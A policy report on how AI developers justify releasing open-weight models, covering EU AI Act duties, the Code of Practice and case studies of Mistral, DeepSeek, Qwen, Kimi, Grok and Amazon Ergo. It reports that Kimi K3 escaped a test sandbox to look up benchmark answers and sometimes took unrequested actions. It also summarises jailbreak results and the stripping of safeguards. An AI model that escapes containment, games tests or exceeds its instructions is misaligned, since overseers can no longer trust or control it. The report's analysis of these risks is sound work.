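Article 53 of the AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models four main duties: to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material. The Act excuses open-source models from the first two, on the reasoning that people can examine these models for themselves. The other two still apply, so the missing information about Large 3's training data may be a legal problem as well as an obstacle to scrutiny.

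The exemption depends on the licence. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, doesn't consider a licence open-source if it forbids commercial use. Apache 2.0 qualifies, but the research licence for Mistral Large 2 doesn't.

The exemption also does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Examples include GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, whether or not they publish the weights.

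Large 4 probably belongs in this group. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors, each capable of about 2.5 quadrillion calculations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If they averaged a third of that speed, together they would have passed 10²⁵ calculations in about five weeks.

### Did Mistral weaken the law?

Mistral's critics accuse it of trying to escape these duties. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Mistral, whose advisers included the former French digital minister Cédric O, had lobbied for lighter rules. In February 2024, less than three months after negotiators agreed on the law, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, said that the talk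 of protecting European champions had been a front for American technology companies. Mistral described Microsoft as its first distribution partner and promised to keep publishing models.

It is hard to tell how much Mistral influenced the law. France and Germany had their own industrial reasons for wanting light rules. The final law kept binding duties for models, which the Commission's 2021 proposal had lacked, although Mistral wanted to regulate only applications. But the toughest duties apply only above a computing threshold that very few models had reached in 2023, and smaller open models received an exemption.

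Mensch tried again in July 2025, joining the heads of dozens of European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. Mistral nevertheless signed the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the Act, while Meta refused to sign. MLex's *AI Act’s code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025) named Mistral among the first signatories on 1 August.

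### How a developer argues that a risk is acceptable

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a threshold test for models with systemic risk, which the developer largely designs itself. For each risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It explains which safeguards each tier requires and why they would keep the risk acceptable. It then applies these criteria with a safety margin, in case its tests failed to draw out the model's full ability or attackers get round the safeguards. It can release the model only if it judges every systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

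The Code's rules don't let a developer accept a greater danger because a model is useful. The Code mentions benefits when it encourages developers to reduce biological risks without destroying useful medical abilities, but benefits have no role in judging whether a risk is acceptable. Mistral's arguments about competition, independence and continuity may explain why it wants to publish a model, but they can't justify an unacceptable risk under the Code.

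Comparable models count in limited ways:

- A developer can study rival models when it gathers background information about a risk.
- It needn't protect a model's weights from theft if a more capable model is already available to download.
- If it shows that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, it can skip some outside evaluation and publication.

The exemption for theft relies on marginal risk, since a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. The third rule is stricter because the developer has to justify calling the reference model safe, and can't choose a dangerous model just because people can already download it. A developer in Mistral's position therefore couldn't meet the Code just by showing that DeepSeek scores higher on hacking.

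Open weights make several of the Code's requirements harder to meet. Safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, to a degree that suits how the developer distributes the model. If a risk becomes unacceptable, the developer should restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, but nobody can recall downloaded weights. Under the Code, developers can partly compensate by looking for signs of misuse in software repositories, known malware and public forums, or by holding back the weights at first and widening access gradually, much as Mistral did with Large 4.

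### How much of the case becomes public?

Before putting a model on the market, a developer writes a report that gives its test results, a detailed justification of the remaining risk, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and how the developer decided to release the model. The report must compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers have drawn out its full abilities. It must also include random samples from the tests so readers can check the scoring. The report is close to the case that a developer of open weights ought to publish, but it leaves out the benefits.

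But the full report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The public gets a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards if published.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) still lists Mistral as a signatory, so Mistral has promised to write a safety framework and, for any model with systemic risk, a report. It had already agreed to publish a safety framework at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but it wasn't among the 12 companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025. Writing one has since become easier because METR (2025) published a free template based largely on the Code. Mistral's public case in its posts on Large 4 rests on benchmark scores, refusal rates and praise from partners. A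 regulator should be able to see much more, including how Mistral decided that the risk was acceptable.

### What had the EU enforced by late 2026?

The Code's promises have had legal force since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. This extension applies to Mistral Large 2 but not to Large 3 or Large 4.

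On 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The first cases to attract wide attention involved closed models. In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

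The Commission was still asking the two companies questions in late November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An open letter from three civil-society groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged the EU to go further if necessary, by testing models, fining developers and removing models from the market. It also noted that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. For example, whether Large 4 passes the threshold depends on a figure that Mistral is best placed to know.

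Withdrawing a model from the market does little about weights that people have already downloaded, so the AI Office needs to see the evidence before release. The Code lets a developer submit its reasons for going ahead on the day it puts the model on the market and, if the Office agrees, send the rest of the report up to 15 working days later. If the developer publishes the weights on the first day, thousands of people could have downloaded them by then.

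Mistral's staged release avoids most of this problem. If Large 4 has systemic risk, the hosted preview probably put it on the market on 6 October, so the full report would have been due by 27 October at the latest, two days before the weights came out. Mistral changed the model after the preview, so it would also have had to finish a new assessment of the improved version before publishing it.

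## How do Chinese developers justify releasing DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi?

OpenAI and Mistral both defended releases partly by pointing to Chinese open-weight models that people could already download. The companies behind those models had their own reasons. DeepSeek's founder has talked mainly about research and China's part in it, while Alibaba's executives have talked mainly about cloud computing. Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up that makes Kimi, wanted reputation and reach. In October 2026 it also made an argument about marginal risk, citing its own test scores.

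### Liang Wenfeng's reasons for opening DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded. Liang explained his thinking most fully in two interviews with the Chinese business publication 暗涌Waves. In May 2023, he said he wanted even small apps to have cheap access to large models, so that a few companies didn't monopolise the technology. In July 2024, he argued that secrecy protects a disruptive technology only briefly, since it hadn't stopped others from catching up with OpenAI. He thought DeepSeek lost little by publishing because its lasting advantage was a team that kept learning. He also expected openness to attract engineers, because they enjoy seeing others build on their work. He called open source more of a cultural act than a commercial one, and he wanted China to contribute original technology instead of relying on other countries' inventions.

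Most of these benefits are scientific or national, though help with recruitment is commercial. The scientific benefit is the easiest to confirm. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 and described how it trained the model, and Hugging Face began an open reproduction within days. Liang's point about secrecy could also support an argument about risk, because if rivals catch up anyway, withholding weights only delays misuse. But that delay may be worthwhile, especially against fraudsters who could not train such a model themselves.

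### What DeepSeek published about R1's safety

DeepSeek's first paper on R1 was almost entirely about reasoning. The company published detailed safety results eight months after it released the weights, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in *Nature*. The authors added the safety information during peer review and put most of it in the supplementary material. The model's download page did not include it.

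Guo and colleagues tested R1 on public safety benchmarks, on DeepSeek's own questions, in many languages, and against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. They judged R1's own safety to be moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and better with DeepSeek's filters on. The filters check a user's message against a list of risky keywords and have a model review the suspicious ones. They run on DeepSeek's servers, so people who download R1 don't get them. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that open release brings a risk of misuse, and advised companies that build services on R1 to install similar controls.

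The difference between R1 with and without filters is part of the risk that releasing its weights added, because people can download the model without filters, while a hosted service alone would have given them roughly the filtered version. However, DeepSeek measured this difference months after releasing the weights and didn't use it to decide anything.

Two weeks after the Nature paper, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025). With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, an updated version of R1, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. The department had an interest in the results, which the Commerce Secretary presented as proof of American superiority, but DeepSeek's own tests had also shown that R1 was vulnerable without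 filters. The jailbreak result matters most for casual misuse, since a skilled attacker can remove refusals by fine-tuning anyway.

DeepSeek's later models are better at hacking. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* describes a penetration test in which models tried to break into simulated systems such as a shop and a bank. DeepSeek V3.2 had made no real progress on it. V4 Flash worked well on its own but never completed an attack, and V4 Pro did not clearly improve on the open-weight models already available. But V4 Pro combined with Z.ai's GLM 5.1 did better than any open-weight model had before. A developer that compares its model with each rival separately would miss the marginal risk from combining them.

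### Alibaba's cloud business

Alibaba published its first Qwen weights in August 2023. Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of its cloud division, said then that the company wanted more developers and smaller firms to benefit from generative AI. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has since said that the company expects to earn money from the free model by renting out the computers that customers who build on Qwen need to run it. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that he wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era. Google gives away Android, its phone software, and earns money from the services around it.

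Alibaba gains commercially from publishing Qwen's weights, because a free model that many developers know brings in customers whom a paid API might not. Users benefit too, since they can run Qwen in their own offices or move it to another company's servers if Alibaba raises its prices. But cloud revenue isn't a benefit to society that could offset harm from misuse. Alibaba has also kept some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max, and sells access to them, which fits a commercial strategy better than a commitment to openness.

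The same plan gives Alibaba a strong reason to make Qwen safe for its cloud customers and a weaker one to worry about private copies. Its main public contribution to safety is Qwen3Guard, a set of open-weight filters released in September 2025 that sort text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Like DeepSeek's filters, they do little to make private copies safer.

Private copies of Qwen matter because Qwen 3 Thinking outscored even a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss on written questions about biological threats in OpenAI's tests. Alibaba's argument about cloud computing doesn't help in judging how dangerous that makes Qwen.

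### Why Moonshot opened Kimi

When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025, Justin Wong, one of its engineers, gave his own view of the reasons on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. He wrote that a closed K2 would have attracted much less attention, and that outside developers had adapted the model to new hardware within a day. He put most weight on technical discipline, arguing that a company can hide a weak model behind a well-designed product, but anyone can test a model whose weights are public. Attention is a commercial benefit, while outside development and technical discipline are partly scientific ones.

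Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July (Chang 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). In the model card, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot wrote that its purpose was to make the model available for "research, deployment, and further innovation", which is hardly an argument for releasing it. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, offers a fuller commercial explanation. Demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Krywko that publishing the weights lets other companies run K3 on their own computers, which spreads it further than Moonshot could alone. US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese laboratories can buy, so the use of other companies'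 computers matters more to Moonshot than it would to OpenAI. Moonshot didn't respond to Krywko's request for comment.

Moonshot also wanted a share of what those other companies earn. Its licence for K3 places commercial obligations on firms that host the model, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. This reduces one of the benefits of openness, because most organisations can't run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model themselves and must rely on a host.

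*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that banks, hospitals and public bodies want a supplier they can hold legally responsible, which downloading a model doesn't give them. The paper adds that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence. That is a good reason not to send confidential records to Moonshot's servers, but it is also an argument for open weights, since a hospital that runs K3 itself doesn't send Moonshot any data.

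### What outside testers found in K3

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability through Moonshot's hosted version and published their results four days before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with leading American models and with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was the best open-weight model at hacking in June.

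| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on software flaws | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model gets credit for progress towards arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target computer. Kimi K3 never got that far, while the leading American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws on average, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On the simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

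K3 looked unremarkable next to closed models, but it was the most capable hacker yet among open-weight ones. The comparison with closed models also makes K3 look less dangerous than it is, because the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, which the public can't do. K3's safeguards were on, and they didn't stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack the network. K3 had refused 94% of malicious hacking requests in Mistral's tests, so it appears to refuse openly criminal requests more reliably than technical tasks that a criminal might set.

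Independent security companies reached similar conclusions. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 considerably more reliable than earlier open-weight models in long attacks, because it kept track of what it had done and recovered from mistakes. GLM-5.2 had solved none of the same challenges. K3 made progress on a harder set but had no verified solutions. The security site Lawfare cited an independent evaluation which found that K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.5, "performs competitively" with leading closed models on structured hacking tasks.

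AISI had chosen GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for its earlier study of open-weight models because they were candidates to lead the field in hacking. It planned to run the same tests on K3 once it could download the weights. According to The Decoder, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. AISI warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

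In August, AISI also reported that K3 had escaped from a test sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and looked up a benchmark's answers online. By then the weights were public, so Moonshot could no longer correct every copy. Moonshot has acknowledged that when a request is ambiguous, K3 can be too proactive and make decisions the user didn't ask for. People who run K3 privately choose their own sandbox, and many will choose a weaker one than a government testing institute would.

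Testers disagree less about K3's behaviour in ordinary conversation. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports safety tests that the developers of a rival open model, unrelated to Kimi K2, ran on several models. K3 scored 0.975 out of 1 for staying safe over long conversations. The rival model beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash overall but trailed K3 on bias, privacy and hacking requests, and on answering harmless questions that sound dangerous.

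In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tried to measure what changes when K3 leaves Moonshot's servers. The audit compared Moonshot's own service, which has a filter, with the official weights running on another company's servers without one. This is the right comparison for judging a release, but Agarwal left K3's reasoning on in Moonshot's service and off in the other, so any difference could come from the reasoning rather than the filter.

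The US government raised another objection in July. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best answers of Anthropic's closed model Fable, and of having access to Nvidia chips subject to US export controls. Even if the first accusation is true and some of K3's abilities already existed in a closed model, releasing K3 could still add risk, because Anthropic could refuse or ban Fable's users, while nobody can ban people who have downloaded K3.

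### Did Moonshot make K3.1 Pro safe enough to open?

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own services in late October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November. The model is K3 with much more training in hundreds of subjects. Moonshot reported that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

The extra training had also made the model better at hacking. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the version it planned to release, Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company said it didn't want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute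 frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot shared this message with Chinese readers too. The Chinese technology site 快科技 mentioned the removal alongside the model's coding results in the headline of *中国最强开源模型杀到！Kimi K3.1 Pro剥离网络攻击数据* (2026).

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which a model writes attacks for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. Maier and AsiaOne agree on the scores for the released and uncut versions, and *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds scores for K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%.

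| Baseline | Baseline's score | K3.1 Pro compared with it | What it suggests about release |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower | Moonshot reduced the risk slightly |
| Kimi K3, already public | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher | Large added risk |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open rival | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower | Little added risk |
| Closed models public for at least three months | Higher, according to Moonshot | Lower | The frontier doesn't move |

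Only the comparison with the uncut model shows what Moonshot's precaution achieved, and it is weak evidence. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21: 17 for the released model, 19 for the uncut one, 18 for DeepSeek's and 7 for K3. The test therefore probably had 21 tasks, or a multiple of 21. If it had 21, K3.1 Pro solved two fewer tasks than the uncut model, and a standard test for small samples gives a p-value of 0.66, so the difference could easily be chance. K3.1 Pro solved ten more tasks than K3, with a p-value of about 0.004. Readers can be confident that K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than K3, but not that removing the data made it worse at hacking.

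The cuts may also have come too late to do much, because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3 and removed material only from the later stages of training. Whatever K3 had learned about hacking was still there. An attacker could also fine-tune the released weights on security material to restore some of the ability. The uncut model gives a rough idea of how much a well-equipped attacker might regain, although retraining a model of this size is expensive.

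K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on a third of the tasks in Moonshot's test but on none of the flaws in ExploitBench, so Moonshot's tasks were probably easier. K3.1 Pro's 81% doesn't mean that it can attack four in five real systems. The scores are more useful for ranking models than for estimating how much damage they could do.

Moonshot's choice of baseline matters more than the cuts. It promised not to extend the "absolute" frontier, which includes closed models, and it said that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That is plausible, since a week before the launch the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that the gap in cyber capabilities was about twice that long. But a rule based on the absolute frontier permits more capable releases each time OpenAI or Anthropic improves its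 models, and it treats an ability that people can use only under a closed provider's safeguards as if everyone had it.

Comparing K3.1 Pro with other open-weight models is fairer, because people can remove the refusals from those too. On that comparison, the case for release depends almost entirely on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The two models' scores probably differed by one task, so K3.1 Pro added little for an attacker who could already run V4.1-Flash. Without V4.1-Flash, the best comparison in Moonshot's published scores would have been K3, and K3.1 Pro would have looked like a large step up in what anyone could download. Comparing each release with what is already public also lets small increases in capability add up.

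Moonshot did name a benefit related to the same risk, arguing that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody reviews. It also argued that such abilities should spread gradually. An organisation could use a hosted model for much of this work unless it has to keep its code private or the provider refuses to reproduce an attack. Mistral had made a similar argument that month and trained Large 4 to be better at hacking, while Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro worse at it. If that worked, it made the model less useful to defenders as well as attackers, and Moonshot didn't estimate either effect.

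Moonshot deserves credit for publishing scores that let outsiders make these objections. Maier called the comparison rare and suggested that other developers report it too. The weights are now public. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December K3.1 Pro trailed the best public closed models by about three months in general ability.

Z.ai instead delayed releasing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 because of the risk that people would use it for hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI allows for this kind of staged release. A delay leaves the model as useful as before, but it helps defenders only if they use the time to fix their software.

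### What Chinese policy asks of developers

Chinese leaders encourage open release. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" and warned against new historical injustice in AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, promised support for open-source communities in its 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy. The benefits in these statements are national and diplomatic. China gains influence if other countries build on its models, and poorer countries gain access to technology that American firms sell.

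China's safety guidance is more cautious. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2025. It warned that flaws in an open-source model spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can more easily train malicious versions. Both are among the main risks that NTIA and Meta had discussed in the United States. But the framework is not law, and it contains no test that developers must pass before publishing weights.

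In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed the voluntary *AI Safety Commitments* of China's government-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour before release and to be open about what the models can and can't do. The commitments resemble those that Western companies made in Seoul, and both let each company decide how much to publish.

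The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, comes closest to the Western companies' safety frameworks. It sets a "yellow line", which gives early warning of a danger, and a "red line", which no model should cross. A developer can release a model below the yellow line with ordinary precautions. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled access, and the developer should stop if a model crosses the red line. These thresholds don't take a model's benefits into account. When the laboratory applied the framework to recent models in July 2025, it found none above a red line, but it couldn't rule out that most had passed the yellow line in biology and chemistry. The framework doesn't bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

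Binding Chinese rules mainly cover services. Under regulations in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative model to the public in China must assess the model's safety and register it with the authorities. Under a supporting technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of prohibited questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. Companies file these assessments with regulators and don't publish them, so DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot may have done more testing than their model pages show. But the filings probably wouldn't settle whether to publish the weights, because the standard is largely about forbidden content, including political content, and applies to the service a company runs, not to a copy that somebody has fine-tuned abroad.

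In October 2026, the government also began to treat some AI abilities as too dangerous to export, when the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate or alter malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws, because of threats to infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems. Moonshot announced its cuts to K3.1 Pro a week later. The timing may be a coincidence, since Moonshot gave its own reason for the cuts, but they are consistent with the proposed controls.

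AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft export rules would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreign customers' access to a hosted model through a website or API. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

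It is unclear whether a general model that writes working exploits, as K3.1 Pro does, would count as a restricted tool for finding flaws. If so, Chinese officials could review the most capable models before their developers publish the weights, which no American agency is required to do. But because public technology is exempt, a developer could also benefit from publishing before the final list takes effect.

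## Which open-weight models came out with little or no risk justification?

Moonshot published enough about Kimi K3.1 Pro for outsiders to dispute the company's reasoning, but other developers have published much less. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the weights of Grok 2.5 with almost no account of risk, and Amazon launched its Ergo model in December 2026 with an argument about control, speed and cost.

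### xAI's Grok models

xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, according to the news site People Matters, and those of Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Musk announced the second release on X, where he called Grok 2.5 the company's best model of the previous year and promised to open Grok 3 in about six months. Jiang, in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, treated the release as a move in the contest with China over free AI models. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* was more critical, pointing out that the licence limited commercial derivatives and that earlier versions of Grok had produced hateful and conspiratorial answers. xAI had fixed those on its own servers, which it can't do for copies that other people run.

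The model card for Grok 2.5 only explains how to use the model. By March 2026, seven months after the release, the European Open Source AI Index had found no paper or preprint about the model and no datasheet (a document describing its training data). The materials released with the weights mention no risks, baseline or tests, and don't identify who approved the release.

xAI could have made a reasonable case in a paragraph. Grok 2.5 was a 2024 model, and DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss were already available when its weights came out. A comparison with those models on a few dangerous tasks would probably have shown that Grok 2.5 added little. The delay before release may have reduced the risk too, but TechBriefly (2026) describes a pattern in which xAI opens an old model once newer versions are stable. On that account the timing follows the company's product schedule. Musk confirmed in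 February 2026 that Grok 3 would be next.

xAI has been just as brief about closed models. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that it had run internal evaluations but gave no details and published no system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a leading model, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its written rules have since become more specific. The version of its Frontier AI Framework that xAI (2025) dated 30 December covers the "release" of models as well as their development and deployment, and declares that the company complies with California's frontier AI law, SB 53. Outsiders can hold any later Grok release to those rules.

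### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026. The model has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion at a time, and is meant for programming and long tasks it carries out alone. In its launch post, Amazon (2026) wrote that customers want open weights because these "put them in control of their AI", whether they run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. It added that Ergo was fast and cheap. On Amazon's own coding tasks, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

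Customers need the weights for control, but mostly not for speed or lower cost. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that Ergo writes more than 400 tokens a second on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, because Bedrock runs it on Amazon's own Trainium3 chips. A customer who downloads Ergo needs a $400,000 to $500,000 server with eight high-end Nvidia chips. Gupta (2026), in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, cites a test in which running Ergo privately cost about twice the Bedrock price. Amazon could therefore have offered its cheapest and fastest version without publishing the weights.

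European customers have a better reason to want the weights. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Amazon Ergo* that Bedrock may send their requests to data centres anywhere in the world, and that Amazon offers no way to keep the processing inside the EU. A company that can't let its data leave Europe has to run Ergo itself or rent it from another host. But Amazon could give that company most of the same benefit by hosting Ergo in Europe.

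Amazon also made a national argument. Peter DeSantis, who runs its AI model and chip teams, said customers were worried about security, regulation and continuity of supply, and wanted an open model "from a partner they trust". Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud business, said there was no competitive American open-weight model.

Amazon deals with Ergo's risks mainly through the licence. As Cornelißen describes it, the licence bans fraud, attacks on other people's systems and deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. It requires human oversight where Ergo helps make decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law. Amazon also states that it neither designed nor tested Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as choosing between job applicants. Customers who run the model themselves are responsible for evaluating and protecting it.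 By 2 December, a day after the launch, versions with the safeguards removed were on Hugging Face.

These terms make the rules clear to honest companies but do little to stop anyone else. The ban on bypassing safeguards could also hinder useful research, because testers have to remove Ergo's safeguards to find out what an attacker could do with it. Cornelißen mentions no exception for such testers. Casper and colleagues complain that some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal trouble.

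Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* requires the company to assess a model's risks in weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research before release. For weapons, the threshold is a material uplift beyond what other public research or tools provide, so it measures marginal risk. If a model crosses a threshold, Amazon has to add safeguards or pause. Amazon also reported through the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, where AI companies describe their safety practices, that it hires specialists to test whether its most advanced models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

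Amazon has published results under its Frontier Model Safety Framework for other models, first for Nova Premier and then for Nova 2.0 Lite. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026) covers a model that Amazon offers only as a hosted service. Since Amazon calls Ergo a "frontier" model, the framework should apply to it, and Amazon presumably ran the tests. But neither Millward's nor Cornelißen's account of the launch mentions a result for weapons or hacking. Those results matter more for Ergo than for Nova 2.0 Lite, because Amazon can still correct or withdraw Nova 2.0 Lite.

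Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) in July that transparency was becoming extremely important and that people wanted to know what data goes into a model. Ergo's licence forbids users to reconstruct its training data with the model. This may protect personal information, but it also rules out one way of learning what the data contains.

### Other American models

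Amazon compared Ergo with four other American open-weight models: Inkling 2 Small, Beam, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Meta's Muse Spark Open. Readers can use the figures to check Wood's claim that none was competitive, and as a rough guide to which models most needed a risk assessment.

| Score | Ergo | Inkling 2 Small | Muse Spark Open | Beam | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.2 | 67.3 | 56.6 | 42.0 | 3.7 |
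| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 46.2 | 12.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 86.2 | 88.4 | 86.3 | 81.9 | 78.7 |

Ergo was well ahead on command-line tasks, but Inkling 2 Small came close on software engineering and did slightly better on professional work. Amazon ran all of these tests itself, and its results can differ from those its rivals report. It scored Mistral Large 4 at 30.1 on Terminal-Bench, where Mistral had reported 41.

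None of the 12 benchmarks in Amazon's full comparison measures dangerous ability. Coding skill is still a warning sign, because Moonshot found that Kimi got better at hacking as it trained the model on many other subjects. On these figures, a developer could justify Nemotron 3 Ultra's hacking risk fairly briefly. Inkling 2 Small needs a fuller assessment because it scored higher on DeepSWE than Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model from the previous generation, which scored 60.1.

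Nvidia's earlier practice was typical of large developers. According to Casper and colleagues, its 2025 report on Nemotron-Nano includes a paragraph about choosing safe training data but doesn't discuss whether the safeguards survive retraining. Nvidia also published NemoGuard, a set of separate filters.

### Ten releases compared

The table below applies the five parts of a complete case to ten releases. "Not published" means that the developer has done or decided something but has not published the details. "Not found" means that a search of the documents in that row turned up nothing, so the information may exist elsewhere.

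| Release | Documents | Benefits | Risks | Baseline | Tests of altered copies | Decision rule and decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Zuckerberg's essay; Meta's test papers, 2024 | Control, cost, security | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | Internet; rival models | Some without safeguards; retraining not found | Not found |
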